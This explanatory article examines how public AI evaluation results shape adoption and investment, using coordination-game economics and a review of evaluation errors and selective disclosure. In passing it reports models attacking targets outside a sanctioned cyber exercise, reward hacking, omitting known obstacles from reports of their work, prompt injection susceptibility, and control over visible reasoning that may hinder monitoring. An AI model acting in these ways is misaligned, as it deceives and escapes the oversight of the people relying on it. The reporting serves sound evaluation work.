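# How publishing AI evaluation results affects investment and deployment decisions

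## What is published about AI evaluations, and who acts on it?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The companies that train models (developers) test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run further tests. Releasing a result to outsiders is called a disclosure, and a disclosure is public if anyone can read it. Readers include investors, rival developers, and the companies and public bodies that use models in their own products or work (deployers). The best decision for each reader often depends on what the others decide. Economists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly in central banking and financial markets. AI evaluations are a recent case, and there is still little direct evidence on them.

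### Capability results and safety results

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A capability evaluation measures what the system can do, for example in hacking or biology. A safety evaluation looks for problematic behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do.

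Some evaluations test a model against an entire computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network named Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and it had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers without human help. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results show what the models can do with their cyber safeguards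 switched off and no human security team defending the network.

Two months earlier, AISI had published a safety result on GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the bounds of a cybersecurity exercise at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra touched no real system, and they turned off the filters that normally block such activity. A security firm might pay for the skill that Zero Energy measured and still refuse to let the model run unattended, because of what it did in the simulations.

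Some results concern both capability and safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written-out reasoning. Customers are unlikely to pay for this ability, and Anthropic takes it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Where the results appear

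A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's card covers seven areas in more than 200 pages and includes both good and bad results. The company claims the best scores to date on several outside benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but also reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is similar, and has sections on outside tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an independent organisation. NPR notes that details of how developers arrived at their figures can be scant.

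Government institutes also publish reports. The UK and the US set up theirs in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says that 11 jurisdictions have followed that model, including the EU, India and Singapore. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

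Independent companies and non-profits also publish evaluations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is typical of reports from security companies. On the firm's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. Independent testers depend on developers for early access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

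Leaderboards rank many models on the same test and take seconds to read, whereas few people will read a 200-page system card. Gray Swan, a start-up, runs a leaderboard called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which follows 17 indicators. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

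### Who decides what

Developers decide whether to release a model, continue with the next one or slow down. They often release a model with restrictions. Anthropic released the model described in its September card in two forms. Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic says that input from outside testers contributes to its launch decisions. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access for advanced cybersecurity work. Test findings can also affect the overall pace of development. In September 2026, OpenAI published more cases of worrying behaviour during testing. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company doubted the industry could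 responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Deployers decide whether to adopt a model and what limits to put on it. A company might want an AI agent, a system in which a model carries out many steps on its own, to handle incoming email. Its main worry may be prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. On Gray Swan's tracker, such attacks succeeded with a probability of 94.3% against the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia, and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Other results can help deployers set limits. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A company might still adopt either model but have an employee check its reports.

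Organisations that don't use AI may still have to act on a capability result, because attackers can use the same models. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of the advice was new and only the urgency had changed.

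Test scores matter to investors as a guide to future profits, which affect whether they fund a company and at what price. Capability results help them estimate what customers will pay for a model and its rivals, and safety results help them estimate the risk of delays, restrictions or lawsuits. Strong hacking ability can raise or lower expected profits, because it increases demand but also gives the developer a reason to restrict who may buy the model. According to the article on the OECD's site, better evaluation will raise both adoption and the returns on AI investment, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

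### Why the decisions depend on one another

Suppose a new kind of AI agent comes on the market, and 100 companies are each deciding whether to build their products on it. Building costs a company $4 million. If at least 60 companies build, other firms find it worthwhile to write tools for the agent, insurers see enough cases to price its mistakes, and common technical standards develop. Each builder then earns $10 million, for a profit of $6 million. If fewer than 60 build, none of this happens, and each builder loses its $4 million. A company that puts the probability of reaching 60 at *p* expects to gain 10*p* − 4, in millions of dollars, so building is worthwhile only if *p* is above 40%.

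With the same agent, two outcomes are stable, one where every company builds and one where none does, because each company does best to do what the others do. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action is more worthwhile when more others take it. The agent's quality still matters. A very reliable agent might be profitable with only 20 companies building, and a poor one would be unprofitable even with all 100. The coordination threshold lies between these two levels of quality. It is the lowest true quality at which enough companies build for the joint effort to succeed. Each company therefore wants to know how good the agent is and what the other 99 believe about it, and a published evaluation can help with both.

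In other cases, news that many companies plan to build is a reason to stay out. If the 100 companies all meant to sell the same service to the same customers, each new builder would reduce the others' earnings.

Suppose a few developers are each willing to slow their capability work so that safety work can keep up, a policy known as pacing, but only if the others do the same. A developer that slows alone loses customers and barely improves safety, since its rivals carry on. A worrying result might persuade the group to slow down together, whereas the companies in the agent example are waiting for good news. This comparison assumes that each developer prefers slowing together to racing ahead while the others slow, which may not be true in practice. If one of them would rather take the lead, shared evidence of danger will not be enough to keep the group cooperating.

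Such decisions can rest on private signals, meaning evidence that only one decision-maker has, such as the results of a company's own month-long trial of the agent on its invoices. A public signal is evidence that everyone sees and knows everyone else sees. AISI's Zero Energy result is close to a public signal, because the trade press covered it within a day and a national agency based its advice on it. A figure deep inside a long system card is only partly a public signal, because anyone can read it but a company has little reason to assume that its competitors have.

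Signals of both kinds contain errors. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal is less noisy. If a model's true success rate on some type of task is 50%, its score on a test of 100 independent tasks will vary around that rate by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points, so the variance is a quarter as large and the precision is four times as high. Adding tasks does not remove errors that come from the method. thezvi recounts that some of OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities from the previous model, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

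A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose all 100 companies have tried the agent in private and every trial went well. Every company then knows the agent is good, but this is not yet common knowledge. Each may still stay out because it fears that the other trials went badly, or that the other companies fear its own trial went badly.

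### When everything arrives on the same day

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented them as "a new standard for professional work", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) carries the same date. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported OpenAI's claim that Astra had scored 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. It also reported that OpenAI had set Astra's standard prices for developers 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. If customers moved to the new model that week, the cause could be the product itself, the comparison with a rival, the lower price or the evaluations in the system card. A change in a competitor's share price would be just as hard to explain.

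OpenAI's September launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and, in the same text, backed the claim with a test of whether models go beyond an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. AISI's simulations, in which the newer model did worse on a related behaviour, appeared 25 days later, so anyone who made a decision on launch day had only the developer's figure.

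The effect of evaluation results is easier to study when they are published separately from a product launch. AISI published its Zero Energy findings two weeks after the November launch, with no new product or price announced at the same time. But the NCSC issued a warning to accompany the findings, so an organisation that tightened its defences that week may have been responding to either one.

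## Why does a public result move people more than the same result learned privately?

A company that reads a published evaluation learns about the model and also learns that other companies have probably read the same result. If it had found that result in its own trial, it would know as much about the model but much less about what others believe. This makes no difference to a decision that depends only on the model. The published result has more influence when the decision also depends on what others do, as when 100 companies are deciding whether to build on a new AI agent and each profits only if enough others build.

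### Matching the truth and matching the others

John Maynard Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers who compete to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The economists Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned this comparison into a model. Each person in a large group chooses a number and loses points for being far from the truth and for being far from the numbers that others choose. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much matching the others counts. The best choice is then:

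best choice = (1 − r) × expected truth + r × expected average choice

Suppose each of the 100 companies is deciding what share of its invoices to hand to the agent. The ideal share equals the agent's true success rate, but a company also wants to stay close to common practice, because auditors and suppliers adapt to it. One company's own trial gave a success rate of 80%, and an equally precise published evaluation gave 60%, so the company's best estimate of the true rate is 70%.

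The company cannot see the other companies' trials, but it expects them to average 70% too. Each of the others will combine its own trial with the published 60%, so the company expects their estimates to average 65%. It expects the others, in turn, to believe that the average estimate is 62.5%. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 60%. The company's own trial counts for less at each step because nobody else has seen it, while everybody has seen the published figure.

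To find how much weight each company ends up putting on its own trial, call that weight w and suppose all the others use it too. The errors in their trials cancel out across a large group, so the average choice is w times the truth plus (1 − w) times the published figure. Let p be the precision of the published figure and q the precision of a private trial. Putting the average choice into the rule above, the company should give its own trial a weight of (1 − r + rw) × q/(p + q). Since all the companies reason alike, this must equal w. Solving for w, and taking the rest as the weight on the published figure, gives:

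weight on the public signal = p / (p + q(1 − r))

With p = q = 1 and r = 0.75, the weight on the published figure is 0.8. A company that cared only about the truth would use 0.5. In the example, the company hands over 64% of its invoices instead of 70%. Errors in the published figure also matter more. If it is 10 points too high, the average choice is 8 points too high, compared with 5 points if nobody cared about matching the others. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, although every company is acting rationally. Under some conditions, it leaves the group worse off.

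A company needs several steps of reasoning to reach a weight of 0.8 on the published figure. If it expects the others to weigh the public and private signals equally, it should put about 0.69 on the published figure. If it expects the others to do the same, it should choose about 0.76, and after one more step about 0.78. People who stop reasoning early will react less to public results than the formula predicts.

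The effect reverses when people want to differ from one another, as companies do when selling the same service to the same customers. In Morris and Shin's solution for this case, with equally precise signals and the same strength of motive as before, the published figure gets only about 36% of the weight. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a wider class of models and found that strategic complementarity, where people want to match one another, makes choices more sensitive to public information and their total more volatile.

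### How private doubt settles a yes-or-no choice

Companies often face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to build on the agent. When everyone knows exactly how good the agent is, we often cannot predict from theory whether all of them will build or none will. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. They called such games global games.

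Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) explains the argument with two investors. Each earns v if both invest, v − 1 if only that investor does, and nothing by staying out. If v is above 1, each should invest whatever the other does, and if v is below 0, neither should. If v is between 0 and 1, it is stable for both to invest and also stable for both to stay out.

Now suppose that neither investor knows v, and each has a private estimate of it with a standard error of 0.1. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out. An investor whose estimate is 0.1 faces a 24% chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Even if the other invests at every estimate above 0, the expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.24, a loss, so this investor stays out too. The same holds for every estimate up to about 0.15. Once both investors know that nobody invests below 0.15, staying out becomes the better choice up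 to about 0.25. Repeating this reasoning raises the cutoff to 0.31 and then further towards 0.5.

The same argument works downwards from 1, where investing is always right, and it also ends at 0.5. The only strategy left is to invest if the private estimate is above 0.5. This threshold stays the same as the private errors get smaller, provided they don't disappear entirely.

Morris and Shin extended the method in 1998 to a large group of currency traders. In their model, as described in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), a central bank keeps its currency at a fixed rate, and traders who sell profit only if enough of them sell to make the bank abandon that rate. Technology adoption can have the same structure. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) notes that a promising network technology may never mature simply because potential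 adopters are pessimistic about whether others will adopt it.

### The threshold with and without a published result

Let t be the true readiness of the agent. Adoption succeeds if at least a share 1 − t of the companies adopt, so at t = 0.4, 60 of the 100 companies must adopt. If t is above 1, adoption succeeds however few companies adopt, and if t is below 0, it fails even if all of them do. Let c be the cost of adopting as a fraction of what a company earns if adoption succeeds. If adopting costs $4 million and success pays $10 million, c is 0.4.

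Each company runs a private trial, which gives t plus a normally distributed error with precision q. The published result z, if there is one, is t plus an error with precision p. N is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below N(x) with probability x. For example, N(0.5) = 0 and N(0.975) = 1.96. The coordination threshold is t*.

*A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) solves a model of this type using two conditions, one for the group and one for the individual. Suppose each company adopts if its trial result is at or above a cutoff k.

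The condition for the group is that, at the threshold, exactly enough companies adopt. The trial results are spread around t* with a standard deviation of 1/√q. The share of companies at or above k is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable is below √q(t* − k), and this share must equal 1 − t*. So √q(t* − k) = N(1 − t*), which is the same as −N(t*), and:

k = t* + N(t*)/√q

The condition for the individual is that a company whose trial result is exactly k expects to gain nothing and lose nothing by adopting. It must therefore put the probability of success at c. Its best estimate of readiness is (pz + qk)/(p + q), with precision p + q, and adoption succeeds if t is at least t*. This gives:

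(pz + qk)/(p + q) − t* = N(c)/√(p + q)

Multiplying both sides by p + q and replacing k with the first expression, the terms in q t* cancel, leaving:

√q N(t*) − p t* = √(p + q) N(c) − p z

Without a published result, p is 0 and the equation reduces to t* = c. A company at its cutoff cannot tell whether it is more or less optimistic than the rest, so it treats every adoption share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the share reaches 1 − t* is then t*, and adopting breaks even when this chance equals c. At a cost of $4 million, adoption succeeds if it needs 60 companies or fewer.

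Now suppose the cost rises to $5 million, so that c = 0.5, and q = 4. Without a published result, t* is 0.50. If an evaluator then publishes a result of 0.6 with precision 1, a quarter of the precision of a private trial, the equation becomes 2N(t*) − t* = −0.6, and t* falls to about 0.475.

Part of this fall comes from the good news about the agent and part from the news being public. We can separate these effects by supposing every company receives the same result of 0.6 in a sealed letter and believes nobody else has received one. The table compares the three cases for an agent with a true readiness of 0.48, which needs 52 adopters.

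| What the companies know | Cutoff for a company's own trial | Threshold t* | Companies adopting when t = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trial only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 48 |
| Own trial and a result of 0.6 that each believes only it has seen | 0.475 | 0.489 | 50 |
| Own trial and a published result of 0.6 | 0.444 | 0.475 | 53 |

The companies have the same evidence about the agent in the last two cases, but adoption succeeds only when the result is public. A company that gets the result in a sealed letter lowers its cutoff because the agent looks better. When the result is published, the company also expects the others to lower their cutoffs, which makes success more likely, so it lowers its own cutoff further. The cutoff falls by 0.056 with a published result and by 0.025 with sealed letters, a ratio of about 2.2. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier in their survey.

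Heijmans finds the same feedback in a model of subsidies. A subsidy that encourages one company to adopt also makes adoption more attractive to the others, which encourages the first company further. His result depends on every company knowing what subsidies the others have been offered.

Publicity also magnifies bad news. A published result of 0.4 would raise t* to about 0.525. If the agent's true readiness were 0.52, that mistaken result would stop an adoption that would otherwise have succeeded. The size of the effect also depends on the result's precision. If the result of 0.6 had a precision of 2 instead of 1, t* would fall to about 0.43. Above a precision of about 5, the equation can have more than one solution, so the model no longer gives a single prediction.

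### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann and his co-authors tested the threshold model on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, as detailed in their 2001 working paper. They ran 25 sessions with 15 participants each, and some students took part in two. Participants repeatedly chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points depending on the stage, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In most sessions, 10 of the 15 had to choose it at Y = 40 and only 5 at Y = 60.

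In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each participant saw a different number within 10 points of it. As the theory predicts, nearly all participants came to take the risky option only when the number they saw was above a cutoff. With a safe payment of 20 and the steeper joining requirement, the risky option began to succeed at an average Y of 40.5 with public information and 44.2 with private information. With a safe payment of 50, the averages were 52.8 and 54.7. Across all sessions, after allowing for other differences, public information lowered the threshold by 2.45 points, which raised the chance of joint success by about 3 percentage points.

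This effect is small, and publicity may not account for all of it. Participants with public information knew Y exactly, while the others had only a rough idea, so the accuracy of their information differed too. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people who are already unsure about Y avoid the extra risk of relying on many others. They also found that no group settled on a threshold that needed more than 12 of the 15 to join.

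For private information, the theory predicted a threshold of 41.8 with the lower safe payment, close to the observed 44.2, but 66.0 with the higher safe payment, far above the observed 54.7. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reports only small differences between public and private information. It also finds that public information moved groups towards the outcome that pays everyone the most, and that changes in the payoffs shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts.

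An experiment in Strasbourg measured the effect of publicity more directly, because each participant saw one public and one private hint that were equally precise. For *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) recruited 288 people for 18 sessions and paired them at random in each round. The computer drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one, all within 10 of the hidden number. Each participant then chose a number and lost points for its distance from the hidden number and from their partner's choice. The experimenters varied r, the weight on matching the partner.

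Since the two hints were equally precise, the weight on the public signal simplifies to 1/(2 − r). The table compares this with participants' average weights from the second half of the rounds, except at r = 0, which had only five rounds. It also gives the weight for what Cornand and Heinemann call level-2 reasoning, in which someone expects their partner to treat both hints equally and chooses the best reply. The control sessions presented the tasks in a different order.

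| r | Theory | Level-2 reasoning | Main sessions | Control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

When only the truth mattered, participants weighed the two hints about equally, as they should. As matching became more important, they relied more on the public hint, but less than the theory predicts. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the weight they gave it exceeded 0.5 by between a fifth and just over a third of the predicted amount, and practice did not bring it closer to the prediction. At r = 0.25, the excess was too small to reliably distinguish their behaviour from the case with no matching.

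At r = 1, where only matching the partner mattered, any rule that both partners follow is stable. The value of 1 in the table is the limit of the formula as r approaches 1. Participants could have matched perfectly by copying the public hint, but many still gave their private hint some weight.

Cornand and Heinemann offer two explanations for the gap between the weights they observed and those the full theory predicts. The first is that people take only a few steps in reasoning about others, and the observed weights are closer to level-2 reasoning than to the full theory. The second is that people underestimate how much the public hint reveals about their partners' beliefs, which Cornand and Heinemann found by asking participants what they thought their partners believed. This mistake explains only part of the gap.

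In some sessions, pairs tried to match using only private hints and earned an average of 10 points per round out of a possible 100. The same groups earned 88 points in a later stage, when they also had a public hint. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the public hint clearly helped, even though it was no more accurate than a private one.

The companies in the invoice example would therefore probably give the published figure a weight of more than 0.5 but less than 0.8. It is hard to be more exact because the experimenters chose r, whereas outside the laboratory someone would have to estimate it. A company spending millions might also think about its rivals more carefully than a student earning about €24 for 90 minutes.

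### Evidence from advertising and lending

Advertising prices offer some evidence of the same effect outside the laboratory. Michael Chwe studied the price of television advertising during the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they would for a smaller audience. One possible reason is that viewers know everybody else is seeing the advertisement too. This should matter for products that people prefer to use when others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, and much less for batteries. According to Morris and Shin's survey, Chwe found that it was advertisers of the first kind of product who paid extra for large audiences. The test is indirect, since it measures what advertisers paid rather than what viewers did, and Chwe had to judge which products belonged in which group.

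Lending is closer to investment. A bank that expects other banks to withdraw from a borrower has a reason to withdraw too. Cornand and Heinemann cite 2009 work by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini on lenders who share a borrower. When information about the borrowing firms became public, on average they defaulted more, their debt fell permanently, and they then borrowed from fewer lenders. This suggests that publicity can strengthen a group's response even among professionals with money at stake.

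### What the model leaves out

The threshold model gives every company equal weight, but in practice one large customer may count for more than 50 small ones. Morris and Shin describe a version of the currency model with one large trader among many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the small ones. A large player can also determine the outcome almost alone. Heijmans recounts how Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy preferred light water reactors, and his preference drove their early development. They came to dominate the nuclear power industry, although there is now strong evidence that two competing designs he knew about were better. If a cloud provider or a government department adopted the AI agent early, the other companies might learn more from that decision than from any published score.

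In the model, everyone also decides once and at the same time. Real companies can wait to see what others do, and they remember how earlier attempts went. Both experiments show that such experience affects results. In the Frankfurt and Barcelona sessions, groups that started with the higher safe payment later succeeded at thresholds about 5 points lower in the lower-payment stage than groups that started with the lower payment. This may be because they had already seen one another cooperate. A series of published results could build confidence in a similar way, but a model with a single result cannot show this.

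It is also unclear what the signals correspond to in practice. Morris and Shin's slides, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), list this among the criticisms of their own approach, because the predictions depend on how precise the public and private signals are relative to each other. The slides also list the problem of prices. If investors trade on what they have learned privately, the price reveals some of it to everyone, so the evidence no longer divides cleanly into public and private. The same could happen if companies that have tried the agent in private talk about it at conferences or advertise for staff to run it.

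Finally, the published result in the model is the truth plus random error, and it appears whether the news is good or bad. Someone with a stake in the outcome may not publish this way. Heinemann and colleagues discuss a firm whose lenders may each pull out if they expect the others to. Once the firm knows its results, it has a reason to hide the bad ones, so the paper argues that regulators should require firms always to give their lenders precise, shared information. Heijmans avoids the problem by assuming that the authority offering subsidies either does not know how good the technology is or commits to its policy before finding out. A developer that tests its own AI model and then writes the system card meets neither condition. If it withholds weak scores, the companies will lower their cutoffs too far, and because the remaining scores are public, each will also expect the others to do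 so.

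## How far can a published result be trusted?

The threshold model assumes that everyone knows how large the error in a published result usually is. Readers of a real evaluation know less. Errors can come from chance, from how testers ran or scored the test, or from faults in the tasks. The publisher also chooses which results to release, and developers who know a test can train for it.

### Chance, method and faulty tasks

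METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A company could not tell from this estimate whether the model would usually finish jobs that take a skilled person 30 hours.

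Safety results can rest on few scenarios too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking as an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario counts for 4 percentage points. UA.News gives a rate of 4.1% for two Claude models, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A single scenario in which the Claude models cheated most of the time could account for that difference, but not for Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%. The tracker is therefore better for separating good models from bad ones than for ranking the good ones.

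A published result also depends on the tester's choice of method, such as how to count an attempt in which the model cheats. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how such attempts were scored, and did not consider the figures robust.

The choice of harness can matter even more. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what tools, memory and attempts the model gets. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which people can solve every environment. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The lower score is fairer for comparing developers because every model gets the same harness. A company that plans to use OpenAI's software may learn more from the higher score.

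The number of attempts can change how a result looks. The tracker's 94.3% figure for prompt injection against Nvidia's model is the probability that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would succeed about 17% of the time. Gray Swan's main figures for chemical and biological misuse are based on a single attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the prompt injection figures.

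Some benchmark tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had checks that reject correct solutions, so a model could lose many points for good work. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which error is larger.

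Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put these kinds of error into one equation:

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Validity here means how well the tasks distinguish between the best models. Doubling validity cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter but does not change the bias. Bias is a particular problem in a published result because it pushes every reader in the same direction.

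### When silence is bad news

A publisher can mislead readers without reporting any false numbers, by releasing only its good results. A classic argument in economics holds that this should not work. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will end up revealing it, even when that quality is poor.

Suppose 100 developers have all run the same test, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody can publish a false score. If they all stay silent, customers assume a score of 50 for each. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. Customers now know that the silent developers scored below 50 and assume 25 for them, so those between 25 and 50 publish as well. Customers then assume 12.5 for the rest, and this continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing.

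This depends on customers knowing that every developer ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news stays hidden when they do not. Suppose only 50 of the 100 developers ran the test, and customers cannot tell which. Let x be the score they assume for a silent developer. The 50 that never ran the test have an average quality of 50. Of the 50 that did, those with scores below x stay silent. There are x/2 of them, and their average score is x/2. Customers are right on average if:

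x = (50 × 50 + x/2 × x/2) / (50 + x/2)

Suppose 50 of 100 developers have run a test. About 21 of them scored below about 41 and hide the result, because customers think better of a silent developer than they would of one that published a score of 30. The published scores average about 71, although the true average is 50. Even if 90 of the 100 had run the test, those with scores below about 24 would stay silent.

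A developer can also run a test several times and publish the best score. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the test has 100 independent tasks, the best of five runs will score about 56% on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other four runs.

Requiring developers to publish every score can discourage testing if testing is optional. Suppose a developer does not know how good its model is, and customers assume a score of 50 for any model without one. If the developer also expects to score 50 on average, it gains nothing on average from a test whose result it must publish, and it still has to pay for the test. If a bad safety result would also delay the launch, it has another reason not to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem for product testing in 1985. A developer that may hide bad scores has more reason to run the test, but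 the results readers see are then skewed towards good scores.

### What published results leave out

To judge how much selection matters, readers need to know what the testers did. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often published results include these details, using about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their sources included leaderboards, records from common testing software and contributions from other researchers.

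They first looked for the minimum information a reader would need to rerun a test. For most tests, this was the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, and the limit on answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. They then grouped the results so that each group covered one model on one test with one measure. Of 50,461 groups, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these details. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and the limits were both missing from every agent test.

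Reuel and colleagues compared reports from developers and independent testers for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the independent reports included 16.6% of them on average.

The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 items that a reader would want, such as the test's purpose and known limitations, and the median benchmark included 10.7% of them. No record in the database linked to a plan registered before the test, although there is a field for one. Without such a plan, a reader cannot easily tell whether a published score is the only one or the best of several.

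These figures may overstate the problem. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card in the database, so the median benchmark had none. A developer's report may also include a setting that gets lost when the score is copied to a leaderboard, though a customer who reads only the leaderboard still won't see it.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where different organisations had reported on the same model, test and measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, which the threshold ignores. On a test of 100 tasks, two fair runs of a model with a true success rate of 50% would differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time, though on a test of 1,000 tasks this would be rare.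 The count therefore doesn't show that half of such scores are wrong, or how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

Better reporting standards would help readers judge how far to trust a result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM*, which proposes a standard for how developers report evaluations of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. With such a standard, readers can see how testers produced a score, but the standard alone does not show which other scores the developer left out.

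### Training towards known tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a published test by training it on the exact questions, but the score then partly measures memory. They can also leave out the questions and concentrate on the types of task in the test, at the expense of others. In that case the improvement is real, but the score is a weaker guide to how the model performs on other tasks.

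*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society but wants a model that does well on all of them. The developer wants a high score, so if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for any others. Truong and colleagues proved that, however the evaluator turns the results into a score, announcing a fixed set will in some cases leave society with a worse model than it could have had.

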